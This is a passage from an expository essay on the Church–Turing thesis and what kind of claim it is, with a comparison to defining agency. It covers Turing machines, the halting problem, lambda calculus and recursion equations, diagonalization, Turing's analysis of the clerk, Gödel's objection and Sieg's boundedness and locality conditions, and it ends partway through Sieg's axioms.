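# Defining computability and agency at different levels, and what kind of claim the Church–Turing thesis makes

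## Levels at which a concept can be defined

In 1936 the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed exact mathematical substitutes for the loose idea of a calculation that a person can carry out by following rules. The two substitutes looked very different but turned out to cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that one of Turing's abstract machines can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. Logicians rely on the thesis when they conclude that no method exists for solving some class of problems, but they have never agreed on what sort of claim it is. Church offered it as a definition, and Emil Post, who had reached similar ideas on his own, called it a working hypothesis.

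The word "agent" has no equivalent of the Church–Turing thesis. Informally, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all written exact definitions, but none has the standing of Turing's definition of calculation. Whether one could gain that standing depends on what lies between an informal concept and an exact definition, which people have studied closely in the case of computability.

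### Functions, methods and machines

A function pairs each input with exactly one output. Doubling, for example, pairs 3 with 6 and 10 with 20. The pairing is different from a method for working it out. There are many methods for doubling a number, and for some functions there may be no method at all.

*The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for an effective method. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. Anyone who follows them without error gets the result in finitely many steps. A human being could carry them out with only pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an effective method, and so is the truth-table test in logic, which determines whether a formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its simple statements by listing the assignments and checking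 each one. A formula with fifty simple statements needs more than a million billion rows, so no one will ever finish its table. The test is still effective, because the technical term doesn't require a method to be practical.

Only the individual steps have to stay small. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, the philosopher Peter Smith (2010) requires a fixed finite bound, from the first step to the last, on the ability that any one instruction calls for. The clerk may need a huge amount of paper and far more time than a human lifetime, but doesn't need more ability as the work goes on.

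Turing modelled his machine on such a clerk. (In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living.) The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the scanned symbol together settle what happens next: which symbol the head writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state follows. The tape and head are only aids to the imagination. Formally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has it, a machine consists of a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of symbols, a starting state s, and a transition function

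δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

Modern versions of the Turing machine add a halting state, in which the machine stops. The tape is unlimited, so no function counts as uncomputable merely because the machine would run out of tape.

Here is a machine that adds one to a binary number. Apart from the halting state it needs a single state, "carry", and it starts with the head on the rightmost digit, as does the version in Salisbury University's *Turing Machine Examples* (2016), a course handout. It has three rules. On a 1, write 0, move left and stay in "carry". On a 0, write 1, move left and halt. On a blank square, do the same as on a 0. Binary 1011 is eleven (8 + 2 + 1), and the run goes like this, with the scanned digit in bold:

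| Step | Tape before the step | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101**1** | writes 0, moves left, stays in "carry" |
| 2 | 10**1**0 | writes 0, moves left, stays in "carry" |
| 3 | 1**0**00 | writes 1, moves left, halts |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The rule for blanks matters only for numbers such as 111, where the head moves past the leftmost digit while still carrying and writes a 1 in the blank square, giving 1000.

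### A function that no Turing machine computes

A counting argument proves that these machines cannot compute every function. One can number all the programs, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the same reasoning shows that there are also more functions on the whole numbers than whole numbers.

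A machine's table of rules is a finite text, so we can code it as a number p and give that number to another machine as input. The halting function h(p, x), for example, is 1 if machine p eventually halts when started on input x, and 0 if it runs forever. If the machine halts, we can find that out by running it. But if it is still running after a year, it might halt later, so we still don't know whether h(p, x) is 1 or 0.

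Suppose some machine H computed h. Then one could use H to build a machine D that, given an input p, first finds h(p, p), that is, whether machine p halts when it receives its own code. If the answer is 1, D loops forever. If the answer is 0, D halts. D also has a code, d. If D halts when run on d, then h(d, d) is 1, so D loops forever. If D does not halt on d, then h(d, d) is 0, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

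Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) went through the paper and found neither the problem nor the proof. Turing meant his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine will go on printing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, because the symbol-printing problem converts easily into the halting problem.

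The proof shows that no Turing machine can compute h. We need the Church–Turing thesis to conclude that a clerk with pencil and paper could not compute h either, even by an effective method of some quite different design.

### Which half of the thesis is in doubt

The thesis is that if an effective method calculates a function, then some Turing machine computes it. The converse, that if a Turing machine computes a function, then some effective method calculates it, is uncontroversial. A machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions, and a person can work through it without thinking, as with 1011 above.

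The other direction is harder because no one can check every effective method, including those not yet invented. There is also no exact test for whether a method is effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditions for effectiveness, but notes that the list leaves the key requirement, that the method demand no insight or ingenuity, unexplained.

The thesis also concerns only which functions fall under the two concepts. It is not, Smith insists, a claim that "calculable by an effective method" and "computable by a Turing machine" mean the same. Two definitions can agree on every case and still differ in what one can do with them, as an example from Hamkins and Nenu shows. Turing called a real number computable if a machine can list its digits. Mathematicians today ask instead for a machine that produces fractions approaching the number at a known rate. Both definitions cover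 exactly the same numbers, but under the modern one a machine can take programs for any two numbers and produce a program for their sum, and under Turing's it cannot. If the machine has to add 0.222… and 0.777…, for instance, it can never safely write the first digit, because the sum may begin 0.999… or 1.000… depending on whether a carry turns up further along.

### Four levels of definition

In a second note, Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, distinguishes three levels at which people work with a concept such as computability.

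1. Everyday use. Here there are familiar examples of computing and some vague explanations, such as "what some machine might compute".
2. A sharpened informal account. For computability this is the effective method: idealised, with practical limits on time and paper set aside, but still in ordinary words.
3. A formal definition, such as computability by a Turing machine.

When we say that a function "can" be computed, everyday use does not settle whether we mean by people or by machines, as they are or as they might be, whether the actual laws of nature must hold, or whether the computation must finish within a reasonable time. Smith thinks these questions have no determinate answers until someone starts to theorise. He finds the same with the idea of a valid argument. If water is necessarily H₂O, "The cup contains some water; so it contains some H₂O" can never lead from truth to falsehood,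 but ordinary usage does not settle whether it is valid. Sharpening an everyday concept therefore involves choices that are not arbitrary but that other people could reasonably make differently. Smith calls it over-ambitious to claim that the result is what everybody meant all along.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that the formal definition matches the sharpened informal account. It does not concern the earlier choices, so some common complaints do not count against it. For example, some Turing-computable functions would take more memory to compute than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. This is a reason to consider the idealised notion of an effective method too broad for engineering, but not to doubt that Turing's definition matches it.

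Smith distinguishes three levels. A comparison with agency needs a fourth, which he does not propose, giving a criterion for deciding whether a physical system computes and what it computes. The formal definition cannot provide this criterion alone, because it applies to sets and functions, and the transition function δ does not determine which voltages in a circuit count as states or symbols. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a further claim about what physical systems can compute.

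David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, also distinguished three levels, which are easily confused with Smith's. His example is a cash register. The top level covers what the register computes and why addition is the right operation for a shop. The middle level covers the notation for the numbers and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals with carrying from right to left. The bottom level covers the physical parts. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register with none of its hardware. Marr's levels all describe the same register at the same time, whereas Smith's are degrees of exactness in a concept and need not involve a device. Marr's bottom level is close to a criterion for physical systems, but it describes the parts that do the adding and assumes that the register adds, which a criterion would have to determine.

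Marr derives addition from four things that shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in separate piles makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions do not quite define addition, although he calls it a theorem that they do. A till that combined the prices x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³ would meet all four, and would charge about £1.26 for two £1 tins. A list of informal conditions can therefore seem complete and still fit more than one formal concept. Anyone who defends the Church–Turing thesis has to show that the conditions on an effective method fit only one.

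The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "level" in yet another sense. *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a declared set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For a driver, a traffic light has one observable, colour, with the values red, amber and green. An engineer who has to build the light needs wavelengths instead. The choice of observables determines which questions about the system make sense, but it does not determine how exactly a word is defined. Two engineers may both record only the three colours, while one defines a "safe junction" by common sense and the other by a complete list of permitted combinations. An earlier paper, *The method of levels of abstraction* (2008), distinguishes the method from levels of organisation,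 levels of explanation and conceptual schemes. Marr's levels would presumably count as levels of explanation.

### What kind of claim a link can be

Anyone who moves from one level of definition to the next makes at least a tacit claim about how the two concepts are related. These claims come in several kinds, which fail in different ways.

A stipulation sets what a word will mean. If a lease begins "the Tenant means the person who signs below", that definition may be awkward, but it cannot be false. A report of usage, such as "British speakers call a cookie a biscuit", is a claim about what people say, so it can be false, and we can check it by listening to them.

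Explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that does some job better. For example, a weather service that has to decide when to issue warnings might define a heatwave as three days in a row above 28 °C. This doesn't accurately report ordinary usage, since speakers never meant exactly that. But it isn't a free stipulation either, because a threshold of 5 °C would lose what people cared about in the old word.

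A theorem relating two concepts is proved from their existing definitions. For example, once it has been proved that a whole number is divisible by nine exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of nine, there is no need to check more numbers. An empirical hypothesis can always be tested on further cases. A shopper who believes that the ripe watermelons are the ones that sound hollow has linked the concept of ripeness to a test, and every melon cut open is evidence for or against that link.

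Smith argues that a theorem can involve an informal concept, so the use of one does not by itself show that the Church–Turing thesis is not a theorem. Smith's example is the proof that some algorithmically computable functions fall outside the formally defined class of primitive recursive functions. Textbooks rightly call this result a theorem, even though "algorithmically computable" is an informal notion.

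One can also accept a link as one kind of claim and reject it as another. Michael Rescorla, in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, endorses the thesis as a claim about which functions are calculable, but denies that Turing's work analyses what "calculable" means. He argues that such an analysis would be circular. A Turing machine manipulates symbols, so it computes a function on numbers only relative to a notation that pairs symbols with numbers. Suppose the notation puts an extra digit in front of each input, giving the halting function's value (0 or 1) for that input. A machine could then "compute" the halting function by copying the first digit. To exclude such notations, one has to require that the pairing be calculable, which uses the concept being analysed. The objection does not affect the thesis itself if one uses ordinary numerals.

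### The formal picture of an agent

The usual formal model consists of an agent and an environment that take turns. At step t, the agent produces an action aₜ from a fixed set of actions, and the environment returns an observation oₜ from a fixed set of observations. The sequence so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on, is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history. The environment is a rule that gives, for each history and new action, either the next observation or a probability for each possible next observation. For a thermostat, the observations are temperature readings, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the latest reading is below 19 °C.

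A deterministic policy is a function from histories to actions, so we can ask whether a Turing machine computes it. But a policy doesn't specify any goals, and every system can be described as having one, even a rock, whose policy gives the same action after every history. Distinguishing agents from rocks requires a further condition, such as that the system's actions tend to increase some quantity, and there is no agreement on what that condition should be.

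Everyday use helps less in defining "agent" than it did in defining "calculable". "Calculable" was vague before 1936, but people already shared a practice of calculating. Many thousands of them in business, government and research computed for a living, using methods that a colleague could check line by line, and one could get from this practice to the effective method mainly by removing the limits on time and paper. There is no comparable shared practice for "agent". An estate agent acts on someone else's behalf, a cleaning agent acts only in the chemist's sense, and people disagree about whether an ant colony or a company pursues goals of its own. One can make the word more precise by requiring goals, independence or learning, but each requirement gives a different set of agents.

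"Calculable" applies to functions, which stay the same however closely anyone watches the clerk at work, whereas "agent" applies to systems, and whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the observables chosen. Floridi describes an agent as a system that changes state in response to stimuli, can also change state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. He argues that each of these properties makes sense only at a stated level of abstraction. A rock watched for ten seconds from ten metres does not respond to anything, but over a longer period it erodes, and it absorbs heat by day and releases it at night. Learning software meets all three conditions for a user who sees only its interactions with its surroundings. Floridi holds that, for someone who reads the code, the software is following rules and so does not change them, and it no longer counts as an agent.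 One may dispute that last conclusion, since a program can follow fixed rules for revising other rules. But the dispute is then about which rules to observe, and a definition of agency has to settle that before anyone can test it against cases.

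## The first formal definitions of computability

Turing's machine was one of four exact definitions of "calculable" that logicians produced between 1931 and 1936, and all four cover the same functions. Church counted the agreement he knew of as evidence for his proposal. The strength of that evidence depends partly on where each definition came from.

### Four definitions

The oldest is the lambda calculus, which Church devised as part of a larger system meant as a foundation for logic. The notation clears up a small ambiguity. "x + 3" can stand for a number, once x has a value, or for the function that adds three. Church wrote λx[x + 3] for the function, and applying it to 2 means putting 2 in place of x. The pure calculus has only variables, brackets and λ, so numbers have to be functions too. The number 2 is the function that applies any given f twice:

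1 = λfx. f(x)  2 = λfx. f(f(x))  3 = λfx. f(f(f(x)))

Adding one means applying f once more, so its formula is λnfx. f(n(f, x)). Stephen Kleene, Church's student at Princeton, works through the case of 2 in a memoir, *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981). Substituting 2 for n gives λfx. f(2(f, x)). The inner part reduces to f(f(x)), which leaves λfx. f(f(f(x))), or 3. A function on the positive integers is λ-definable if some formula leads from every input to the right output by substitutions like these.

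Subtracting one is much harder. Church had almost convinced himself that no formula could do it when Kleene found one, in a dentist's office early in 1932. Kleene's formula starts from (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly replaces (a, b, c) with (b, c, c + 1), which gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5). After n rounds the first number is n − 1 (or 1, if n is 1). Kleene went on to find formulas for every calculable function he could think of. In 1934 Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that Church's larger system was inconsistent, but the lambda calculus could still be used on its own.

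The second definition uses equations. Kurt Gödel, famous for his 1931 proof that formal systems of arithmetic contain undecidable sentences, presented it in lectures at Princeton in 1934. He was building on a suggestion in a letter from the French logician Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive in this sense if a finite set of equations settles each of its values by two mechanical rules: put a numeral in place of a variable, and replace an expression with another that a derived equation makes equal to it. With S for "the next number", two equations define addition:

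f(x, 1) = S(x)
f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y))

To add 2 and 2, we substitute 2 for x and 1 for y in the second equation, which gives f(2, 2) = S(f(2, 1)). The first equation gives f(2, 1) = 3. Replacing f(2, 1) with 3 gives f(2, 2) = S(3) = 4.

The equations must yield exactly one value for every input, so an equation like f(x) = f(x) does not qualify. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, anticipated an objection. One calculates a value by listing derived equations until one gives the value, and a reader might not call this method effective without a constructive proof that such an equation will appear. Church replied that such a reader should interpret "there exists" in the definition constructively, and he left the reader to decide what counts as constructive.

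Emil Post's definition describes a worker. In *Finite Combinatory Processes* (1936), Post imagined someone moving along an endless row of boxes, each of them empty or marked with a stroke. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box right, move one box left, and check whether the present box has a mark. To represent the number n, one marks the first n boxes to the right of the starting point. These directions then add one:

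1. Move one box to the right, then follow direction 2.
2. Check the box. If it has a mark, follow direction 1. If not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

Given two marks, the worker passes both, marks the third box and stops.

Post's idea is nearly the same as Turing's. The machines in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) print digits on alternate squares and use the squares in between for rough notes. A machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs four states. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

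### How the equivalence proofs work

To compare such different systems, Church and Kleene borrowed a device from Gödel's 1931 paper and coded formulas as numbers. Church gave every opening bracket the number 11, every closing bracket 13, λ the number 1, and the variables a, b, c, … the primes 17, 19, 23, …. The code of a formula is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5, …, each raised to the number of the symbol in that position. The formula {a}(b), which applies a to b, has the symbol numbers 11, 17, 13, 11, 19 and 13. Its code is therefore

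2¹¹ × 3¹⁷ × 5¹³ × 7¹¹ × 11¹⁹ × 13¹³,

which has 65 digits. A number factors into primes in only one way, so one can always get the formula back.

Once formulas are coded as numbers, "this formula becomes that one by a single substitution" is a relation between two numbers, and recursion equations can define it. If a formula F λ-defines a function, one can compute that function recursively for an input m by listing the codes of all the formulas that F(m) can turn into, finding the first fully reduced one, and reading off which number it stands for. Each of these operations is recursive, and so is their combination.

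For the other direction, suppose that a set of equations with code number e defines a function φ. Let T(e, x, y) hold when y codes a complete derivation, from those equations, of the value for input x. Let U(y) be the value at the end of that derivation. Then

φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)),

where μy means "the least y such that". Checking a finished derivation takes only primitive recursion, a simple kind in which the value at n + 1 comes from the value at n. All the open-ended searching is in μ. Kleene already had lambda formulas for primitive recursion and for μ, so he could write one for any recursive function. He later pointed out that the method applies directly to Turing machines as well. One only has to let y code the stages of a machine's run.

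Kleene proved that every recursive function is λ-definable, and he and Church independently proved the converse. Turing learned of the Princeton work just as he was about to send off his paper. He added an appendix outlining a proof that his notion of computability is equivalent to λ-definability, and gave the details in 1937. Post correctly expected that his worker could compute exactly the recursive functions, but he didn't prove it.

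These proofs need a way to translate between models, because Turing machines work on strings of symbols, recursion equations on numbers and the lambda calculus on its own formulas. Rescorla's example of a notation with the answers to the halting problem written into it shows how a bad translation could make an uncomputable problem look computable. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, report that the choice of translation can't affect the comparison as long as it gives different objects different numbers and preserves the structure of the domain. This largely removes the worry. Rescorla's notation appears to fail that condition, since no machine using it could add one to a number.

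### The diagonal test

Four definitions can agree and all be too narrow. Logicians had a standard way of exposing a definition that is too narrow, and it works on the primitive recursive functions. Addition, multiplication and powers all belong to this class, and every function in it is calculable. One can list all the definitions in order, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Say the list begins with n + 1, 2n and n². Now define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1, taking the values along the diagonal (in bold) and adding one to each:

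| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(n) = n + 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| f₁(n) = 2n | 0 | **2** | 4 |
| f₂(n) = n² | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Anyone can calculate g(n) by looking up the nth definition, working out its value at n and adding one. But g differs from each function fₙ on the list at n, so g is calculable but not primitive recursive. Adding g to the list still leaves out a calculable function, because the same construction works on the longer list. Wilhelm Ackermann had published a different example in 1928, using recursion on two variables at once, and in the 1930s Rózsa Péter studied a hierarchy of double, triple and higher recursions.

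When Church first proposed that the λ-definable functions were all the calculable ones, Kleene tried to refute him by diagonalization. He soon saw that he could not carry out the construction effectively, and by the next day he supported the proposal.

The obstacle is easiest to see with partial functions, which Kleene brought into the theory in 1938. A partial function may have no value for some inputs, as when a machine runs forever. List all the programs, and let φₙ be the partial function that the nth program computes. Let g(n) be φₙ(n) + 1 wherever φₙ(n) has a value. A machine can compute g by running program n on input n and adding one to the result. This procedure is also a program on the list, say the kth, so g is φₖ. Then φₖ(k) = φₖ(k) + 1, which would be a contradiction if φₖ(k) were a number. But program k, given input k, begins by running program k on input k, which starts the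 same process again, so it never adds one. Therefore g has no value at k, and the argument does not produce a computable function that is missing from the list.

Setting g(n) to 0 wherever φₙ(n) has no value makes g defined everywhere, and the resulting function is not on the list. But calculating it requires determining which programs halt on their own numbers, and no Turing machine can do that. Nor can a Turing machine list only programs that always halt and still include at least one for every function such programs compute. If it could, the first construction would again produce a computable function missing from the list.

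The test therefore does not refute the thesis, but it does not prove it either. As with the halting function, it leaves open whether a clerk could calculate the gap-filled g in some other way.

### What the authors thought they had done

Church wrote that he wanted to "propose a definition of effective calculability". He gave reasons for thinking that it matched the vague intuitive notion, as far as such a choice can be justified, so it was not a free stipulation. Apart from the agreement between λ-definability and recursiveness, his main reason was an argument about algorithms. An algorithm produces a series of expressions, each calculable from the ones before. If every such step is a recursive operation, the whole calculation is recursive too. Church acknowledged that he was assuming the steps are recursive, and remarked in a footnote that it is hard to see how "algorithm" could have an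 exact meaning at all without some such interpretation.

Post thought "definition" was the wrong word. He complained in a footnote that it hid a fundamental discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He called the identification a working hypothesis, though he granted that Church and others had already taken it well beyond that stage. He planned to devise wider and wider accounts of what a worker could do and show that each one reduced to his account with boxes. If he succeeded, the hypothesis would become something like a natural law. Only then, he thought, could results such as Church's become conclusions about all methods of solving a problem.

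Church replied in a review of Post's paper that effective calculability has no exact sense before someone defines it, so neither does a hypothesis about it (Olszewski, 2005, *Church's thesis as an empirical hypothesis*). Olszewski finds the quarrel strange, since Church had tried to justify his definition and the two positions seem reconcilable. But Post has the stronger case on one point. Church claimed in his title that a problem is unsolvable, and a bare stipulation about the word "calculable" could never show that people cannot solve a problem.

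Gödel was harder to convince. Church wrote to Kleene in 1935 that Gödel had called the proposal to use λ-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had responded by offering to prove that λ-definability covered any definition Gödel could propose that seemed even partly satisfactory. Gödel soon presented the recursion equations, but he said decades later that in 1934 he was not at all convinced that they covered every possible recursion. Turing's paper apparently persuaded him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his verdict that Turing's analysis was correct "beyond any doubt". In his 1937 *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church coined the name "Turing machine" and conceded that Turing's version makes it immediately evident that the definition matches the ordinary notion of effectiveness. Turing was more guarded. In a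 passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote, he says that all arguments for the match are fundamentally appeals to intuition, and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

Kleene later introduced the word "thesis". He dates the name "Church's thesis" to his 1952 book, "or almost" to a 1943 paper, and he also seems to have coined "Church–Turing thesis" in 1967. He held that nobody could prove the thesis because the original notion is vague and intuitive.

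In a short 1946 lecture at Princeton, printed in his *Collected Works Volume II* (1989), Gödel said that computability was the first interesting epistemological notion to receive an absolute definition, "one not depending on the formalism chosen". Provability does depend on the formalism, because reflecting on any formal system leads to new axioms that are just as evident as the old ones, and so to a stronger system. Moving to a stronger system doesn't make any more functions computable. "By a kind of miracle", Gödel said, the diagonal procedure doesn't lead outside the concept. He added in a 1965 footnote that a function of integers is computable in a formal system containing arithmetic exactly when it is computable in arithmetic.

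Gödel hoped for similar definitions of provability and definability, and *On formalism freeness* (Kennedy, 2013) takes up this programme for definability. Gödel himself suggested defining definability by treating all the ordinals (numbers that continue counting into the infinite) as already named. The resulting concept is stable because adding a notion of truth for the language makes no new sets definable. But it makes uncountably many sets definable, and Gödel admitted some justice in the objection that this is no longer the intuitive concept. Since a stable formal concept can still be the wrong one, Gödel's "miracle" does not settle whether the stable concept of computability is the one that people had in mind.

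### What agreement is evidence for

The equivalence theorems relate one formal definition to another, so they would still be true if the Church–Turing thesis were false. They do support the view that the definitions describe one natural class of functions, whose boundary doesn't depend on the choice of notation. Church made a claim of this sort when he had only two definitions to compare. Kleene used it as one of two arguments for the thesis. The other was that every calculable function anyone had examined had turned out to be recursive. The Polish logician Józef Pepis, who corresponded with Church, complained in a passage Olszewski quotes that Church and Turing offered no convincing argument, only the empirical fact that nobody knew of a counterexample.

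A natural class of functions can also be too small to include everything computable. The primitive recursive functions, for example, can also be defined as the functions that a program can compute if the number of rounds in each of its loops is fixed before the loop starts. Someone who met these two definitions first might have taken their agreement as a sign that they captured calculation in general. The diagonal test would have revealed the mistake by producing a computable function outside the class. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the recursive functions, because the test has not produced such a function there.

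The agreement among the four definitions still doesn't show that the assumption they share is correct. They all treat a calculation as a series of separate steps on finite arrangements of symbols, with each step simple enough to be recursive itself. If people had an effective method with a step that wasn't recursive, all four definitions would miss it and still agree with each other.

Georg Kreisel proposed a function that shows where such a step might come from. The proofs in a suitable constructive system of arithmetic are numbered. If the nth proof establishes that a number with a certain property exists, and specifies such a number, m, then the function's value for n is m + 1. Otherwise the value is 0. Finding the value seems to require understanding the thought that a proof expresses, not just manipulating its symbols. The function turned out to be mechanically computable, so it is not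 a counterexample, but a real one might resemble it.

The usual reply is that the definitions had very different origins. Church wanted a clear notation for functions in a system of logic, and was surprised by how much it could compute. Herbrand and Gödel were generalising the equations used to define functions on numbers. Turing and Post considered a person carrying out a computation. An accidental restriction in one definition would be unlikely to appear in the others with exactly the same effect.

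This agreement is a good reply to the suspicion that the class is an artefact of one formalism, but it is weaker than the number of definitions suggests. Turing's and Post's definitions are so alike that they hardly count as two starting points. Church, Kleene and Gödel were talking to each other in Princeton, and Post had read Church's paper. More importantly, all the definitions assume that each step is simple, so their agreement cannot support that assumption. It needs a direct argument about what a person calculating can do in a single step, and Turing's paper contains one.

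## Deriving the thesis from assumptions about calculation

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, argued that a machine can carry out any single step that a person can take when calculating. Later logicians rebuilt his argument as a derivation from axioms or found other premises that lead to the same conclusion.

A derivation supports the thesis only if its premises are easier to accept than the thesis itself. *Proof of Church's Thesis* (Casares, 2012) assumes that a person's capacity to manipulate symbols equals that of a universal Turing machine with a finite tape. (A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of its rules.) The thesis follows in a few lines. But anyone who doubts the thesis will doubt the assumption for the same reasons, so the derivation gives them no reason to accept the thesis.

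### Turing's clerk

Turing imagines someone calculating on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book. He assumes several limits on this person and gives his machine a feature to match each one.

| Assumption about the clerk | Feature of the machine |
|---|---|
| Writes in squares on a strip of paper | A tape |
| Tells apart only finitely many symbols | A finite alphabet |
| Sees at most B squares at once | Scans B squares |
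| Changes one symbol at a time, in a square already in view | Rewrites one scanned square per step |
| Looks next at squares at most L away from those in view | Moves by at most L squares |
| Has finitely many relevant states of mind | Finitely many internal states |
| Acts as the state of mind and the visible symbols determine | A table of rules |

Several of these limits come from perception. Turing argues that if there were infinitely many symbols, some would differ by arbitrarily little. In a footnote, he treats a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Infinitely many such patches can't all be at least some fixed distance from one another, so nobody could tell them all apart.

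This limit barely restricts the clerk, because a row of symbols can serve as a new symbol, as 1 and 7 do in 17. But nobody can read a long row at a glance, which is why there is a bound B on how many symbols the clerk can observe at once. Turing's example is 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999, which most people can tell apart only by counting the digits (the first has sixteen nines, the second fifteen).

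The bound L has a similar basis. One might object that a clerk can jump straight to a distant square that carries a special mark, as a reader can jump to Theorem 12. But when the mark is long, the jump is itself a small calculation made up of simpler steps. To find Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to compare numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil.

Turing limits the number of states of mind for the same reason he limits the number of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the clerk would confuse them. This is less convincing for states of mind, because there is no ink to measure. He therefore offers a version of the argument without them. Suppose the clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything. Before leaving, the clerk has to write a note that explains how to do the next step and how to write the next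 note. Everything in the clerk's mind that matters to the calculation must then also be on paper. The notes might keep getting longer, so Turing also assumes that one can state in formal logic how each stage of the work leads to the next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't matter how remarkable the states of mind are, as long as there are finitely many. With ten symbols and five squares in view, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible views. For each state of mind, a 100,000-line table can give the clerk's action for each view, and a machine can follow the table without understanding anything. An ordinary Turing machine, which reads only one square at a time, can do the same work. If the five squares are side by side, it moves across them and records their symbols in its internal state, which requires a very large but finite number of states.

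The argument therefore requires perception and memory to have some bound, but the size of the bound doesn't matter. A clerk who could take in a million squares at a glance would need a longer table but could not calculate any more functions. The argument could fail only for a clerk with unbounded eyesight or memory.

The clerk already has unlimited paper and time, so the limits on eyesight and memory need explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Turing's limits describe human senses and minds or are part of the idea of an effective method. The second reading makes the argument stronger. If a method required ever finer discrimination, its later steps would need abilities that its earlier steps did not, and Smith's account of an effective method rules that out. But on this reading the limits are partly a decision about which methods to count as effective.

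Two of the assumptions have little to do with perception. The first, that the clerk's next action depends only on the present symbols and state of mind, holds because the instructions have to be exact. The second, that a tape can replace the page, is about geometry. Turing mostly just asserts it, although a step within a small area of a page may involve squares far apart on a tape. His student Robin Gandy complained that he argued this point "much too briefly".

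Gandy still credited Turing with outlining a proof of the theorem that a Turing machine can do the work of any clerk subject to these limits. The theorem leaves open whether the limits hold for everyone who follows an effective method.

### Gödel's objection

Gödel had praised Turing's analysis, but he later objected to its limit on the number of states of mind. In a remark published in 1972, he wrote that the mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing". A person may have only finitely many distinguishable states of mind at each stage, but that number may grow towards infinity as a procedure goes on.

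Kleene replied that an algorithm is something that one mathematician can describe completely to another before anyone applies it. Boker and Dershowitz quote him asking how someone could explain, in a finite interview, a procedure that depends on states of mind that will develop only after the interview. This answers Gödel as far as the Church–Turing thesis goes, since an effective method is by definition a finite list of exact instructions, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about mathematicians.

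Turing himself allowed for something similar. He defined a sequence δ whose nth digit is 1 if the machine with code n goes on printing digits forever, and 0 otherwise. No machine computes δ. Turing wrote that, as far as anyone knew, people might still be able to calculate as many of its digits as they liked, but they would need "an essentially new method" whenever their existing methods could produce no more.

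The Hungarian logician László Kalmár was willing to call such a function effectively calculable without requiring one uniform method for all inputs. Without some further condition, every function would then count as effectively calculable. For example, the halting function is either 0 or 1 for any given machine and input, so either "write 0" or "write 1" gives the right answer. The calculator must therefore also know which instruction is right. Whether this is possible for every input depends on whether mathematicians can keep inventing methods forever, and that depends on human creativity, which an effective method may not draw on. According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel realised that his incompleteness theorem doesn't by itself imply that the human mind surpasses every machine.

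### Boundedness and locality

Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher and historian of logic, reduced Turing's limits to two conditions on a person who calculates, whom he calls a "computor". Boker and Dershowitz report them as follows:

- Boundedness: a computor can immediately recognise only a bounded number of configurations.
- Locality: a computor can change only configurations that he or she immediately recognises.

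Sieg gives two reasons for these conditions. The first is that human senses are evidently limited. The second is the norm that the most basic steps must need no further subdivision, so the computor has to recognise directly whatever a step operates on.

To turn the conditions into axioms, Sieg represents each state of a calculation as a finite set built up in finitely many stages from simple atoms. He then fixes a finite list T of patterns and an operation G on those patterns. Every state x must have a next state z such that:

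1. x contains exactly one largest pattern from T, which Sieg calls the causal neighbourhood of x.
2. Applying G to the causal neighbourhood gives a region of z, and only the choice of atoms in that region is left open.
3. z consists of that region together with everything in x outside the causal neighbourhood.

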